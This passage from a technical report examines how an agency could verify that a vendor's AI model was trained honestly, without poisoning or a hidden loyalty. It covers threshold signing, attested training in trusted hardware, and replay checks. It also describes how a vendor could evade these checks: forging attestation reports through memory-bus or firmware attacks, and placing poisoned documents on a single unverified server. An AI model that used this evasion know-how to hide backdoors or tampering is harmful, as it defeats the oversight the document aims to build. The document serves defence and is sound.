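Holder 1 receives $f(1) = 12$, and holders 2 to 5 receive 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can work back to its value at zero. Holders 1, 2 and 3 calculate $3 \times 12 - 3 \times 23 + 40 = 7$. Two holders learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both of their points. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime number, which is what makes this last claim exact.)

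Shamir's method has a weakness when people use it for signing. Three holders have to bring their shares together on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the key and sign alone from then on. FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020, removes this step. It produces a Schnorr signature, whose central calculation is

$$z = r + c \times s$$

Here $s$ is the private key, $r$ is a fresh random number, and $c$ is a hash that depends on the message. The formula uses only addition and multiplication, so the holders can each compute a piece of it. Say $c$ is 2 and holders 1, 2 and 3 pick the random numbers 4, 1 and 5, which add up to 10. Someone with the whole key would get $z = 10 + 2 \times 7 = 24$. The holders use the same multipliers as before (3, −3 and 1):

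- Holder 1 sends $4 + 2 \times 3 \times 12 = 76$.
- Holder 2 sends $1 - 2 \times 3 \times 23 = -137$.
- Holder 3 sends $5 + 2 \times 40 = 85$.

The pieces add up to 24, and nobody has assembled the key. The full protocol adds an earlier round in which the holders commit to their random numbers. It also gives each holder two random numbers per signature, to block a forgery that exploits several signing sessions running at once. If the holders generate their shares jointly, the complete key never exists, even at the start.

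A FROST signature looks like an ordinary signature from one key, so the agency can't see who took part in signing. FROST may also need new software. For hardware devices, the OMS signing tool accepts only certain keys, which programs normally use with ECDSA, a different signature scheme.

A simpler option is to give each holder a separate key and have the agency count valid signatures. Sigstore protects its own root of trust this way, with five keyholders and a default threshold of three, according to its signing instructions. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes how the project chose keyholders from different companies, industries and regions, who were to create their keys on hardware devices during a live stream. Separate signatures are probably better than FROST for a government buyer, because they show who approved the model and let the agency require particular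 signers.

### How much protection does a threshold give?

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and that these chances are independent. With one holder, the chance of a bad signature is 5%. With a 3-of-5 threshold, at least three of the five have to be corrupt:

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.00116$$

This is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, compared with 5%, or 1 in 20, for a single holder. The 5% is only an illustration, but the improvement is large for any small probability.

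The assumption of independence does most of the work. If all five holders are employees of the vendor, one executive may be able to instruct them all. Suppose this executive also has a 5% chance of being corrupt and that the holders always obey. The chance of a bad signature is then 5% plus a small amount for the cases where the executive is honest but three holders are not. The total is 5.1%, slightly worse than having one holder who answers to nobody. The risk depends on how many holders the executive can instruct:

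| Holders who obey the executive | Chance of a bad signature |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.12% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.18% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.8% |
| 3 or more of 5 | 5.1% |

Adding more employees as key holders therefore does little to protect against the vendor's leadership. Some key holders have to be people the leadership can't dismiss, promote or pay.

### Who should hold the keys?

The obvious candidates to hold shares of the signing key are the vendor, an outside auditor and the government. A plain 3-of-5 threshold can't require both the vendor and an outsider to sign. If the vendor holds three shares, it can sign alone. If it holds two, the outsiders hold three and can sign weights the vendor never produced.

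A 3-of-4 threshold avoids both problems if the vendor holds two shares and the auditor and the government hold one each. Every signature then requires at least one share from the vendor and one from outside. Under the same 5% assumptions, with an executive who controls both vendor shares, the chance of a bad signature is about 0.5%. However, the group can't sign if it loses more than one share. With separate keys, the agency could instead write the rule directly, for example by requiring one signature from the vendor and one from the auditor.

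The office that buys the model shouldn't hold the government's share of the signing key, because a corrupt official there would then have both the share and leverage over the vendor. An evaluator outside the executive branch, of the kind FAI proposes, would be a safer holder. Spreading the holders across countries would also make coercion harder, since a government can most easily compel people within its own borders. Foreign holders are probably unacceptable for a classified model, which leaves the agency more exposed to pressure from its own government.

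### Hardware keys and recovery

Each holder should keep their key in a device that signs without releasing the key. Large organisations use hardware security modules for this, and individuals can use smart cards or USB devices such as YubiKeys. These devices stop an intruder from copying the key and using it elsewhere for years, but anyone who can operate the device, or change a file before it reaches the device, can still get a malicious file signed. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their backdoor before the company signed the software, so the company would still have signed it with a key kept in such a device.

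With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, the vendor has no key to store, but an attacker who controls the login account or automated job used for signing can still sign a model. The vendor has to protect that account or job as carefully as it would protect a key.

Holders also lose devices, leave their jobs and go on holiday. According to the Sigstore keyholder manual, holders can expect two or three scheduled signing events a year, plus unplanned ones, and should take their signing hardware on longer trips or warn the others. A 3-of-5 scheme still works if two holders are missing. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable, signing fails 0.12% of the time, compared with about 23% if all five must sign.

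If a share goes missing, the remaining holders can replace the whole set without changing the public key. In the toy example, they could add the curve $x + 2x^2$ to the original one. Holder 1's share goes from 12 to 15 and holder 2's from 23 to 33, but the value at zero is still 7. An old share is then useless alongside the new ones. In practice the holders generate the added curve jointly, so none of them can undo the change. Shamir's original method is also useful for emergency backups, where people do need to reassemble a key. A manual from the security firm Distrust describes smart cards that are kept in separate places and that holders bring together for this purpose.

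If an attacker has obtained enough key shares to sign, the vendor has to revoke the key and tell every customer. This can be slow. FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, and SolarWinds (2021) planned to revoke the certificate it had used to sign the infected software on 8 March 2021. Revocation can also invalidate good releases signed with the same key. If signatures are logged and independently timestamped, customers can show that a release came before the theft.

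### Holders who sign without checking

A threshold also fails if the holders approve whatever appears on their screens. If all five read the hash from the same internal web page, an intruder who alters that page can get all five to sign a hash of the intruder's choosing. The probabilities above assume that each holder decides independently.

Some software projects solve this by having each signer build the program separately. StageX's *Decentralized Multi-Sig Signing* describes a Linux distribution that requires signatures from at least two maintainers, each with their own build environment and a key on a smart card. An attacker has to compromise both environments or persuade two maintainers to collude in public view. StageX argues that one signer isn't enough, citing the 2024 xz incident, in which a trusted maintainer of a widely used compression tool released versions with a backdoor. It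 has kept the minimum at two because requiring more would slow down releases.

This method is hard to apply to AI models, because a second signer can't afford to repeat a frontier training run, and repeating it wouldn't produce an identical hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a more limited check, in which several people authorise each deployment and someone independently verifies that the deployed model matches the checkpoint they authorised. They also recommend logging who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it is supposed to behave.

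Each holder should obtain the weights directly, hash them on a machine that the vendor's release team doesn't control, and compare the result with the hash of the model that the auditor tested. This would catch an intruder who swapped the file between testing and signing, but not a vendor who poisoned the model before the tests began, because the tested file and the signed file would be the same. To detect that, the outside holders would need evidence from the training run.

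## How can hardware vouch for a training job?

A vendor can run a training job inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and have the processor sign a record containing hashes of the training software, data, settings and finished weights. This gives the agency evidence for claims 2 and 3 that relies on trust in the chip makers rather than the vendor's word. Researchers have produced such records with little overhead, but only for models far smaller than the agency's.

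*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built with Intel SGX, which protects the memory of a single program. Its "proof of training" is a signature over hashes of the model, its architecture, the training data and the settings. Laminator ran without a GPU, and the largest model tested had about 14.7 million parameters. Three of the four Laminator researchers then worked on a successor for language models, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

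### One attested job, step by step

Suppose the vendor trains a model with PAL\*M. The job runs in a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) make the whole virtual machine a TEE. The server's operator still chooses the disk image the machine starts from, and could choose one with a doctored training program. TDX therefore hashes the image at launch, and the final record includes the hash.

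The GPU needs its own attestation because most of the computation happens there. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the H100 produces one, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, the chip's built-in software. It then combines the factory key with measurements of that firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurements.

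Software in the virtual machine traces the report's certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. Altered firmware would fail this comparison. A GPU with no confidential mode couldn't produce the report, and the auditor would see that the report was missing from the final record.

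The server's operator can tap the connection between the processor and the GPU. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, therefore agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and the two derive 44 keys from it to encrypt or sign the data they exchange. Counters in the encryption make the GPU reject an old message if the operator resends it.

The training program can now load its inputs, hashing them as they enter protected memory. It trains the model and hashes the resulting weights. The virtual machine then requests a report from the processor containing the image's hash, the input and output hashes, and a value such as a timestamp that ties the report to this job. The processor adds a code that only its hardware can compute. An Intel program called the quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report, and Intel calls the signed report a quote.

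The agency's auditor checks the signature and then compares each entry with something it already has:

| Entry in the quote | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the virtual machine's image | The training software the auditor has reviewed |
| GPU report | NVIDIA's reference values |
| Hashes of the architecture, settings and tokenizer | The vendor's declaration |
| Hash of the training data | The data manifest |
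| Hash of the output weights | The 140 GB delivery |

This closes the gap in signed records. In the toy example, an attested job would have hashed the vendor's hidden training example along with the declared one, so the data hash would not have matched the declared list.

A quote covers one stage of training, so a model trained in several stages needs several quotes. PAL\*M's quote for fine-tuning includes the hash of the starting weights, which should equal the output hash in the previous quote. If the vendor leaves out a stage, the auditor will find a starting hash that no earlier quote contains. The same method covers preparing the data before training and compressing the weights afterwards.

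### Hashing data that the program reads in random order

A dataset's hash is useful only if the program trained on the data that was hashed. When the dataset fits in the virtual machine's protected memory, the program can load it once, hash it and train on that copy. Larger datasets stay on an ordinary disk that the vendor controls. If the program hashed the whole disk before training, the vendor could then alter a file before the program read it. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record as the program reads it.

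The difficulty is that training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. A run that read records A, B and C would get a different hash from one that read C, A and B. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result for the same collection of records in any order:

$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b \in B} h(b)^{M_b}$$

Here $M$ is the collection of records that the program read, $B$ is the set of all possible records, and $M_b$ is the number of times record $b$ appears in $M$. The function $h$ turns each record into a number. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, which for a prime $q$ means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$.

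Suppose $q$ is 101 and three records turn into 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520 in whatever order they are multiplied, and dividing it by 101 leaves a remainder of 96. If the vendor replaces the second record with one that turns into 13, the product becomes 2,730 and the remainder is 3. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime so that a vendor can't feasibly find substitute records that give the same remainder.

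The vendor could also try to reorder the records without altering them. If the program asked for record 2, the disk could return record 3, and vice versa. The product would stay the same, but the vendor would control the order in which the model saw the data. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with the position the program requested. Record 3 in position 2 gives a different number from record 3 in position 3, so the final hash changes.

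Because the multiset hash ignores order, it can't show the order in which the program chose to read the records. To determine that, an auditor needs the random seed to be among the attested settings. The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus run, which stopped before using all its planned data, would have produced a hash that didn't match the full dataset. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more work per record as the dataset grows.

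If the data's owner has published only an ordinary hash, PAL\*M can produce a separate quote showing that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash came from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of books.

### What the extra record costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on one H100 with 94 GB of memory. They summarise the overhead as less than 11% for common operations, but it varies greatly with the operation and where the data is held. The table gives the share of total running time that PAL\*M added.

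| Operation | Data in protected memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch | 0.014% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing the same three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing text for training | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 42.5% |

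One of the MMLU results slightly exceeds the headline figure of 11%, as does one test of a chat session, at 11.4%. The percentages also understate the slowdown in the slow cases, because they are shares of the longer, attested run. Measured against the run without PAL\*M, preparing text took 60% longer and calculating statistics took 74% longer. The choice of baseline hardly matters for training GPT-2, which took 425 minutes with PAL\*M instead of 401, or 5.9% longer.

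The multiset hash accounts for most of the overhead when data comes from disk. It takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, regardless of what the program does with the record next. This added little to GPT-2 training, which took 43 milliseconds of computation per record, but proportionally much more to text preparation, which took only about 4 milliseconds. A vendor needs to prepare a dataset only once and can reuse the quote for every later run. A different multiset hash, based on elliptic curves, cut the hashing overhead by 47% in one test.

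The hashing could probably keep up with a much larger run. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens would make about 15 billion records of the length used for GPT-2. At 2.4 milliseconds per record, one processor core would take more than a year to hash them all. The multiplication can be divided among machines, so a thousand cores would finish in about ten hours.

Model size is a more serious limit. GPT-2 is the only model the team trained from scratch, and the agency's model has about 560 times as many parameters. Its 140 GB of weights wouldn't fit in the memory of the GPU they used. The fine-tuning tests used larger models but changed only a small set of added weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues think several machines could each attest their share of the data and combine the hashes, but they leave training across machines to future work.

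### Confidential computing on newer GPUs

PAL\*M's figures leave out the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the comparison runs also used it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured that overhead in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each job with the protection on and off on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation.

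During inference, when a finished model answers queries, the protection reduced output by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software. Much of the larger loss on a single GPU came from the GPU waiting while the software copied each new token back to the processor through the encrypted connection. Copying the tokens in the background removed nearly all of the loss.

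Good configuration may explain part of the improvement over earlier results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the protection reduced output by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another on the previous GPU generation.

Protection slowed training more than it slowed well-configured inference. The same training work on a 41-billion-parameter model took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it, or 13% longer. A second model, with about 43 billion parameters, took 11% longer. When the team trained the first model with 8-bit numbers to save time, the slowdown rose to 24%.

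The extra time came from encrypting the results that the eight GPUs constantly exchange, while calculations within each GPU ran at almost full speed. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) had already identified these exchanges as the bottleneck by imitating protected GPUs in software. Better software can't remove this delay as easily as it can for inference.

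If PAL\*M's overhead for GPT-2 carried over to the 41-billion-parameter model, attested training would take about 20% longer than ordinary training. That would be acceptable for a government contract, though perhaps unwelcome to a vendor racing its competitors. The estimate covers only one server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation, start-up time or traffic between servers, or test whether the protection was secure. They also note that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data takes a slower route through the processors. This could matter a great deal for frontier models, which vendors train on thousands of GPUs.

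### Checking an ordinary GPU from a trusted processor

Many data centres still use GPUs that have no TEE. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a processor's TEE to check the work of an ordinary GPU. They designed the system for differentially private training, which limits how much each example can influence the model and then adds random noise. The noise protects people in the training data but makes the model less accurate, so a company might falsely claim to have added it.

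The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights, and each training step works as follows:

1. The GPU calculates an update from a batch of examples and commits to it.
2. The TEE secretly decides whether to check this step, with a 10% chance of doing so.
3. If it checks the step, it recalculates the update from the same examples and compares the two.
4. The TEE adds the noise and updates its copy of the weights.

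The recalculation runs in the background so that the GPU doesn't have to wait. If every check passes, the TEE releases the final weights with a certificate. When Ge and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on a single GPU, the system at this 10% rate took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. Training entirely inside the processor's TEE would have taken at least eight times as long.

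A vendor that falsified 50 updates would have a $0.9^{50}$ chance of escaping every check, so the TEE would catch it about 99.5% of the time. With only 5 false updates, that would fall to 41%. Ge and colleagues accept this risk because 50 false updates barely improved the model's accuracy in most of their tests, so a vendor that wanted a better model would gain little by cheating.

That argument doesn't apply to a secret loyalty. A vendor trying to implant one doesn't care about accuracy and might need only a few well-chosen updates. Ge and colleagues say that their tests don't cover every attack of this kind. Private training also caps the size of each update, whereas in ordinary training a single false update could change the weights much more.

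Because of rounding, the TEE has to tolerate small differences between the GPU's results and its own, and a dishonest vendor could also hide small changes among them. The TEE keeps a running total of the differences and stops the job if the total gets too high, which limits the hidden changes but doesn't eliminate them.

### A signing key that only the attested job can use

After an attested run ends, the vendor could fine-tune the model further and deliver the altered weights. The agency would notice if it compared the hash of the delivered weights with the one in the quote. The agency could make the change harder to overlook by accepting only weights signed with a key that nobody at the vendor holds.

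*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases keys only to attested software. The user writes a policy listing the software that may receive secrets, and gives it to a key service that runs in its own TEE. When a confidential virtual machine starts, it sends attestation reports for itself and its GPU to the service. If the reports satisfy the policy, the service issues a signing key to a component of the machine's operating system. This component hashes the AI program, signs the hash and sends it to the service, which releases the program's secrets only if the policy also lists that hash.

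The second check is necessary because a cloud administrator may be able to open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. The machine would still pass its own attestation, since it started from the right image. EnclaveX keeps the program's secrets from the administrator by giving them only to the program and disabling the functions that could copy its memory.

Schambach and colleagues built EnclaveX to protect customers' data, but the agency could use the same arrangement for weights. The secret would be a key for signing a finished model, and the policy would release it only to the declared training program. In the toy example, the attested job would produce the weight 0.58 and sign it. If the vendor later trained on another example and got 0.61, the old signature wouldn't match, and no employee would have the key to make a new one. The vendor could get a valid signature by running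 the extra training as a second attested job, but that job's record would include the extra example.

This works only if the program signs the hashes of its data and starting weights together with the finished weights. Otherwise the vendor could run the approved program on undeclared data and get a valid signature. The vendor's leadership must also be unable to change the policy, or they could add another program to the list. The auditor should therefore approve the policy and check the key service's attestation. Schambach and colleagues measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, but they tested only inference.

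### What the agency still has to trust

Duddu and colleagues identify two sources of trust, the chip maker's keys and outside organisations that certify facts such as where a dataset came from. Someone who controlled the relevant Intel and NVIDIA keys could produce a valid attestation quote for a job that never ran. The agency also relies on NVIDIA for the reference values that define acceptable GPU firmware.

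Matching those values shows that a GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws. Outsiders cannot inspect most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing software. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the content of certain control messages but leaves information about their order exposed. A hostile operator might be able to change that information to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

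Chantasantitam and colleagues used the Tamarin Prover to verify PAL\*M's protocol mathematically, but the proof assumes that the hardware works as intended and treats the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit. PAL\*M is not designed to resist physical attacks, which researchers have already used to break TEEs, or attacks that infer secrets from clues such as timing.

The auditor also has to trust the training code, which is the part it can do most about. A hash identifies the program that ran, but not what it does. The program could download an extra file and leave it out of the data hash, or carry poisoned examples in its own code. The auditor therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces an image with the attested hash. This is a large job, because PAL\*M's image contains a full operating system and several machine-learning libraries as well as the training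 program. Whenever the vendor updates any of them, the hash changes and the auditor has to review the new version.

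## Can hardware attestation be forged?

Researchers have forged attestation reports for both Intel and AMD processors, in one case with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed either physical access to a server or control of its low-level software, and a vendor that trains a model in its own data centre has both.

### Who guards the machine?

Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly for customers who rent computers. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues explain in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that these designs assume an attacker who controls all the server's software outside the TEE. Encrypted memory also protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later. The designs don't protect against someone who tampers with the hardware while it runs, because they rely on the building's operator to keep such people out.

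This arrangement suits a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company. The cloud company would gain little from stealing one hospital's records and could lose many customers if it were caught. When a vendor attests its own training run, however, the company guarding the machines is the one the agency wants to check. The attestation report doesn't help, because it identifies the processor and the software but not the building they are in.

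### TEE.fail: forging an Intel report

*TEE.fail*, an attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. The team built the device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The attack works because Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. If the number 7 at some address always appears as "K4", someone who sees K4 there twice knows that the same number has come back, even without decrypting it. The team used repeats like this to recover the key that certifies a processor's attestation reports.

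The processor was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. The team could use its key to sign a report about any software, even software that had never run. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It describes one forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest trust level.

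The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation without stealing a key from the company. They ran GPU work with no TEE protection and presented a genuine report from a different computer as their own.

A vendor could use the same method to hide part of a training run. In the toy example, it could forge a quote that pairs the hash of the declared example with the hash of the file containing 0.61, and all the auditor's comparisons would succeed.

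Researchers had published two related attacks about a month earlier, both on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap recovered a signing key from Intel SGX in under 45 minutes, also for less than $1,000. Battering RAM goes beyond watching memory by using a device that makes several addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets an attacker get at protected data (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). TEE.fail matters more for new training runs because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

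Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's latest server processors, where they extracted keys belonging to a program inside the TEE, but not the key that signs attestation reports. Other researchers have forged AMD reports using software alone.

### Fabricked: forging an AMD report without touching the server

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's system for protecting virtual machines. The attacker controls the server's main software and motherboard firmware, as a data centre's operator normally does.

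A separate security processor inside the AMD chip sets up a table that records who may write to each part of memory. The motherboard's firmware, which AMD's design treats as untrusted, helps configure how data moves around the chip. Schlüter and colleagues found that the security processor didn't check that this configuration was locked, and that the chip sent some of the security processor's memory writes by routes meant for other devices. An attacker could therefore divert the writes that should have set up the table, and the security processor would continue without detecting that they hadn't arrived.

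Without a working table, the attacker could overwrite the stored hash of the virtual machine's software. The researchers started a modified virtual machine, and its attestation report matched the unmodified machine's report every time. They could also switch on a debugging mode after attestation and then read or change the machine's memory. A vendor could use that mode to interfere with a training job it had started honestly.

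AMD acknowledged the flaw in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists fixes, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025, for four series of server processors. It also gives the minimum firmware version that a verifier should accept in an attestation report, so an auditor can reject unpatched machines.

That check depends on the report giving the true version. AMD derives the key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a secret root seed in the chip. With three versions, the newest version's key would come from hashing the seed once, the next from hashing it twice, and the oldest from hashing it three times. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so someone who breaks the oldest firmware can't work out the newer keys. But anyone who has the root seed can calculate all of them.

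Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root seed from an AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan) processor. They could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including patched ones. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, a way of running unauthorised firmware that exploits older flaws. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, firmware released since 2021 blocks it.

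This reply would reassure a customer whose server stays up to date, but not an agency checking the server's owner. A dishonest owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed, and forge a report that shows the latest version. The agency should refuse attestations from Milan processors when the vendor, or anyone it might collude with, controls the machines.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both decline to treat TEE.fail as a fault in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) offers fixes for a different attack that needs physical access, as a precaution beyond what AMD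 formally promises.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects this defence, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers never promised that protection, but his objection fits this use well. An agency that asks for attestation because it doesn't trust the vendor needs protection from the vendor's own technicians.

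The four adversaries differ in how easily they could use these attacks. An outside intruder usually can't physically reach the servers, but one who gained full control of an unpatched AMD server could use Fabricked. An employee would need access to both a server's hardware and its operating system, and a physical attack in a guarded data centre involves several people who might reveal it, according to the survey by Ritual's employee.

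The vendor's leadership can grant all the necessary access, and $1,000 is negligible compared with the cost of training a large model. A government might not need a device. The same survey argues, while calling the point speculative, that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they ship, and that a government could compel them to disclose signing keys.

A large training run might be harder to forge than a small one. If 1,000 servers each had to attest their share of the work, one crew taking 15 minutes per server would need 250 hours to steal all the keys. However, a vendor hiding a few hundred poisoned documents could send them all to one server and forge only that server's report.

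### What would restore trust?

The available remedies protect against different attacks, and each one leaves the agency relying on somebody:

| Remedy | What it restores | Whom the agency must trust |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved machines | Rejection of reports from machines outside the list | Whoever guards the listed machines |
| Proof of location | Evidence that the job ran in a known data centre | The data centre's owner |
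| Inspected or government-run site | Control over who touches the hardware | The inspectors, or the officials who run the site |
| Patches and key revocation | Protection from known software flaws and known thefts | The chip maker, to find and announce them |
| Non-deterministic memory encryption | Protection of keys from people who can watch memory | The chip maker's new design |

A verifier can accept reports only from a list of approved machines because each processor has a unique identifier, which the chip maker's certificates link to its attestation key. In Sakurai's system, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier rejects reports from any other processor. A key stolen from an unlisted machine is still tied to that machine's identifier, so the verifier rejects reports forged with it. The check takes about 5 milliseconds. But Sakurai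 assumes that attackers have no physical access to the listed machines. A list signed by the vendor would only confirm that the job ran on machines the vendor could have tampered with.

Intel is developing a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), still a draft, describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's community forum, announced a first version of the accompanying tool, which extracts machine identifiers. An ownership statement would help the agency most when it names an owner other than the vendor.

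Rezabek and colleagues tie the attestation report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records how the server started. The data centre's owner issues the component's certificate, so the verifier learns who owns the data centre that houses the server. Rezabek and colleagues assume that this owner is a disinterested third party with a reputation to protect. That assumption is reasonable if the vendor rents its servers from an independent cloud company, less reasonable if the cloud company has invested in the vendor, and unreasonable if the vendor owns the data centre.

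According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running on its servers, but Google signed no such evidence for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, so someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked as if it came from a Google data centre. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead sends people to witness where each processor is. Its planned continuous monitoring isn't in use yet, so a vendor could open a server after the witnesses leave.

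For a vendor with its own data centre, inspection is probably the best remedy available now. Inspectors would have to check the memory slots, seal the servers, and watch them until training ended. They would also have to guard against keys the vendor had stolen before they arrived. They could do this by performing Intel's factory reset, which gives a machine a new identifier, and approving only the new identifiers.

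Moving the job to a government site would keep the vendor's technicians away from the hardware, but it would give government officials physical access to it. A corrupt official could forge a report or try to steal the model. Shared custody would reduce this risk. For example, opening a server could require both the vendor and an independent evaluator to be present.

Patching fixes Fabricked but not TEE.fail, because Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, as Chuang and colleagues report. Revocation works only if someone knows that a key has leaked, and a vendor that steals a key from its own server won't report the theft. Even when a patch exists, the agency may hear about it late. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud operators have to learn of a flaw before their customers do in order to fix it, although the operators may be the attackers. AMD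 published its Fabricked bulletin more than four months after releasing the first server fix.

Non-deterministic encryption would remove the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail relies on. Intel's earlier processors for personal computers used it but could protect only up to 512 MB of memory, and Intel moved to deterministic encryption to support up to 1 TB on servers. The server design also dropped protection against replayed memory, which new hardware would need to stop attackers who alter memory as well as observe it. Sakurai considers waiting for such hardware unrealistic as of 2026, but it is the only remedy in the table that could make physical attacks much harder while the vendor keeps sole control of the building.

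### Runs attested before anyone knew

A stolen attestation key can also cast doubt on old runs, because the forger can put any date in a report. The agency can prevent backdating by having its auditor record each quote in a transparency log as soon as the job ends. A quote logged in 2024 can't have been forged with a key stolen in 2026. But the log can't show whether the vendor already had the key in 2024. The weakness behind TEE.fail has been in the processors since Intel sold them, although it became public only in October 2025.

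With Fabricked, it is easier to tell which stored quotes are in doubt, because an auditor can pick out those from unpatched firmware. These quotes may well be honest, but they are now weak evidence if the operator had a motive to cheat. For Milan processors, even the firmware version in a stored quote could be false.

A forged report does more damage if other systems release secrets to any machine whose report passes verification. WireTap used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines share a master key, and obtained the secret seed that the network gives to trusted machines. A vendor with one forged report could similarly persuade a key service to release the key for signing finished weights. Every later signature from that key would be doubtful, including those on models whose training was declared honestly. Using a new signing key for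 each run would limit the damage to one model.

The agency should keep processor identifiers, firmware versions and inspection records along with the attestation quote, so that an auditor can work out which runs a newly discovered attack affects. The auditor should also keep the vendor's training record, so that they can recompute part of the run to test the vendor's account without relying on the processor's key.

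## Can a verifier re-run part of the training to check it?

An auditor can recompute short stretches of a training run on separate machines and compare the results with the vendor's training record (the checkpoints, data order and settings saved during the run). This replay check gives evidence for claims 2 and 3 without relying on a chip maker's key. Researchers have replayed steps exactly for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The auditor has to see the data and the weights, and usually has to allow for small differences in results between machines, even when the training record is accurate.

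### Replaying one segment

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the idea as a way to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work done on other people's computers. The vendor keeps a record with four parts:

$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$$

Here $\mathbb{W}$ holds the weights after every $k$ steps, $\mathbb{I}$ lists the examples used in each step, $\mathbb{H}$ holds hashes of those examples, and $\mathbb{A}$ holds settings such as the step size. To check the segment that starts at step $t$, the verifier loads the recorded weights $W_t$, runs the next $k$ steps and gets $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

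$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

The toy model with one weight can show a segment with $k = 3$. Its step size is still 0.05.

| Step | Input | Right answer | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5800 |
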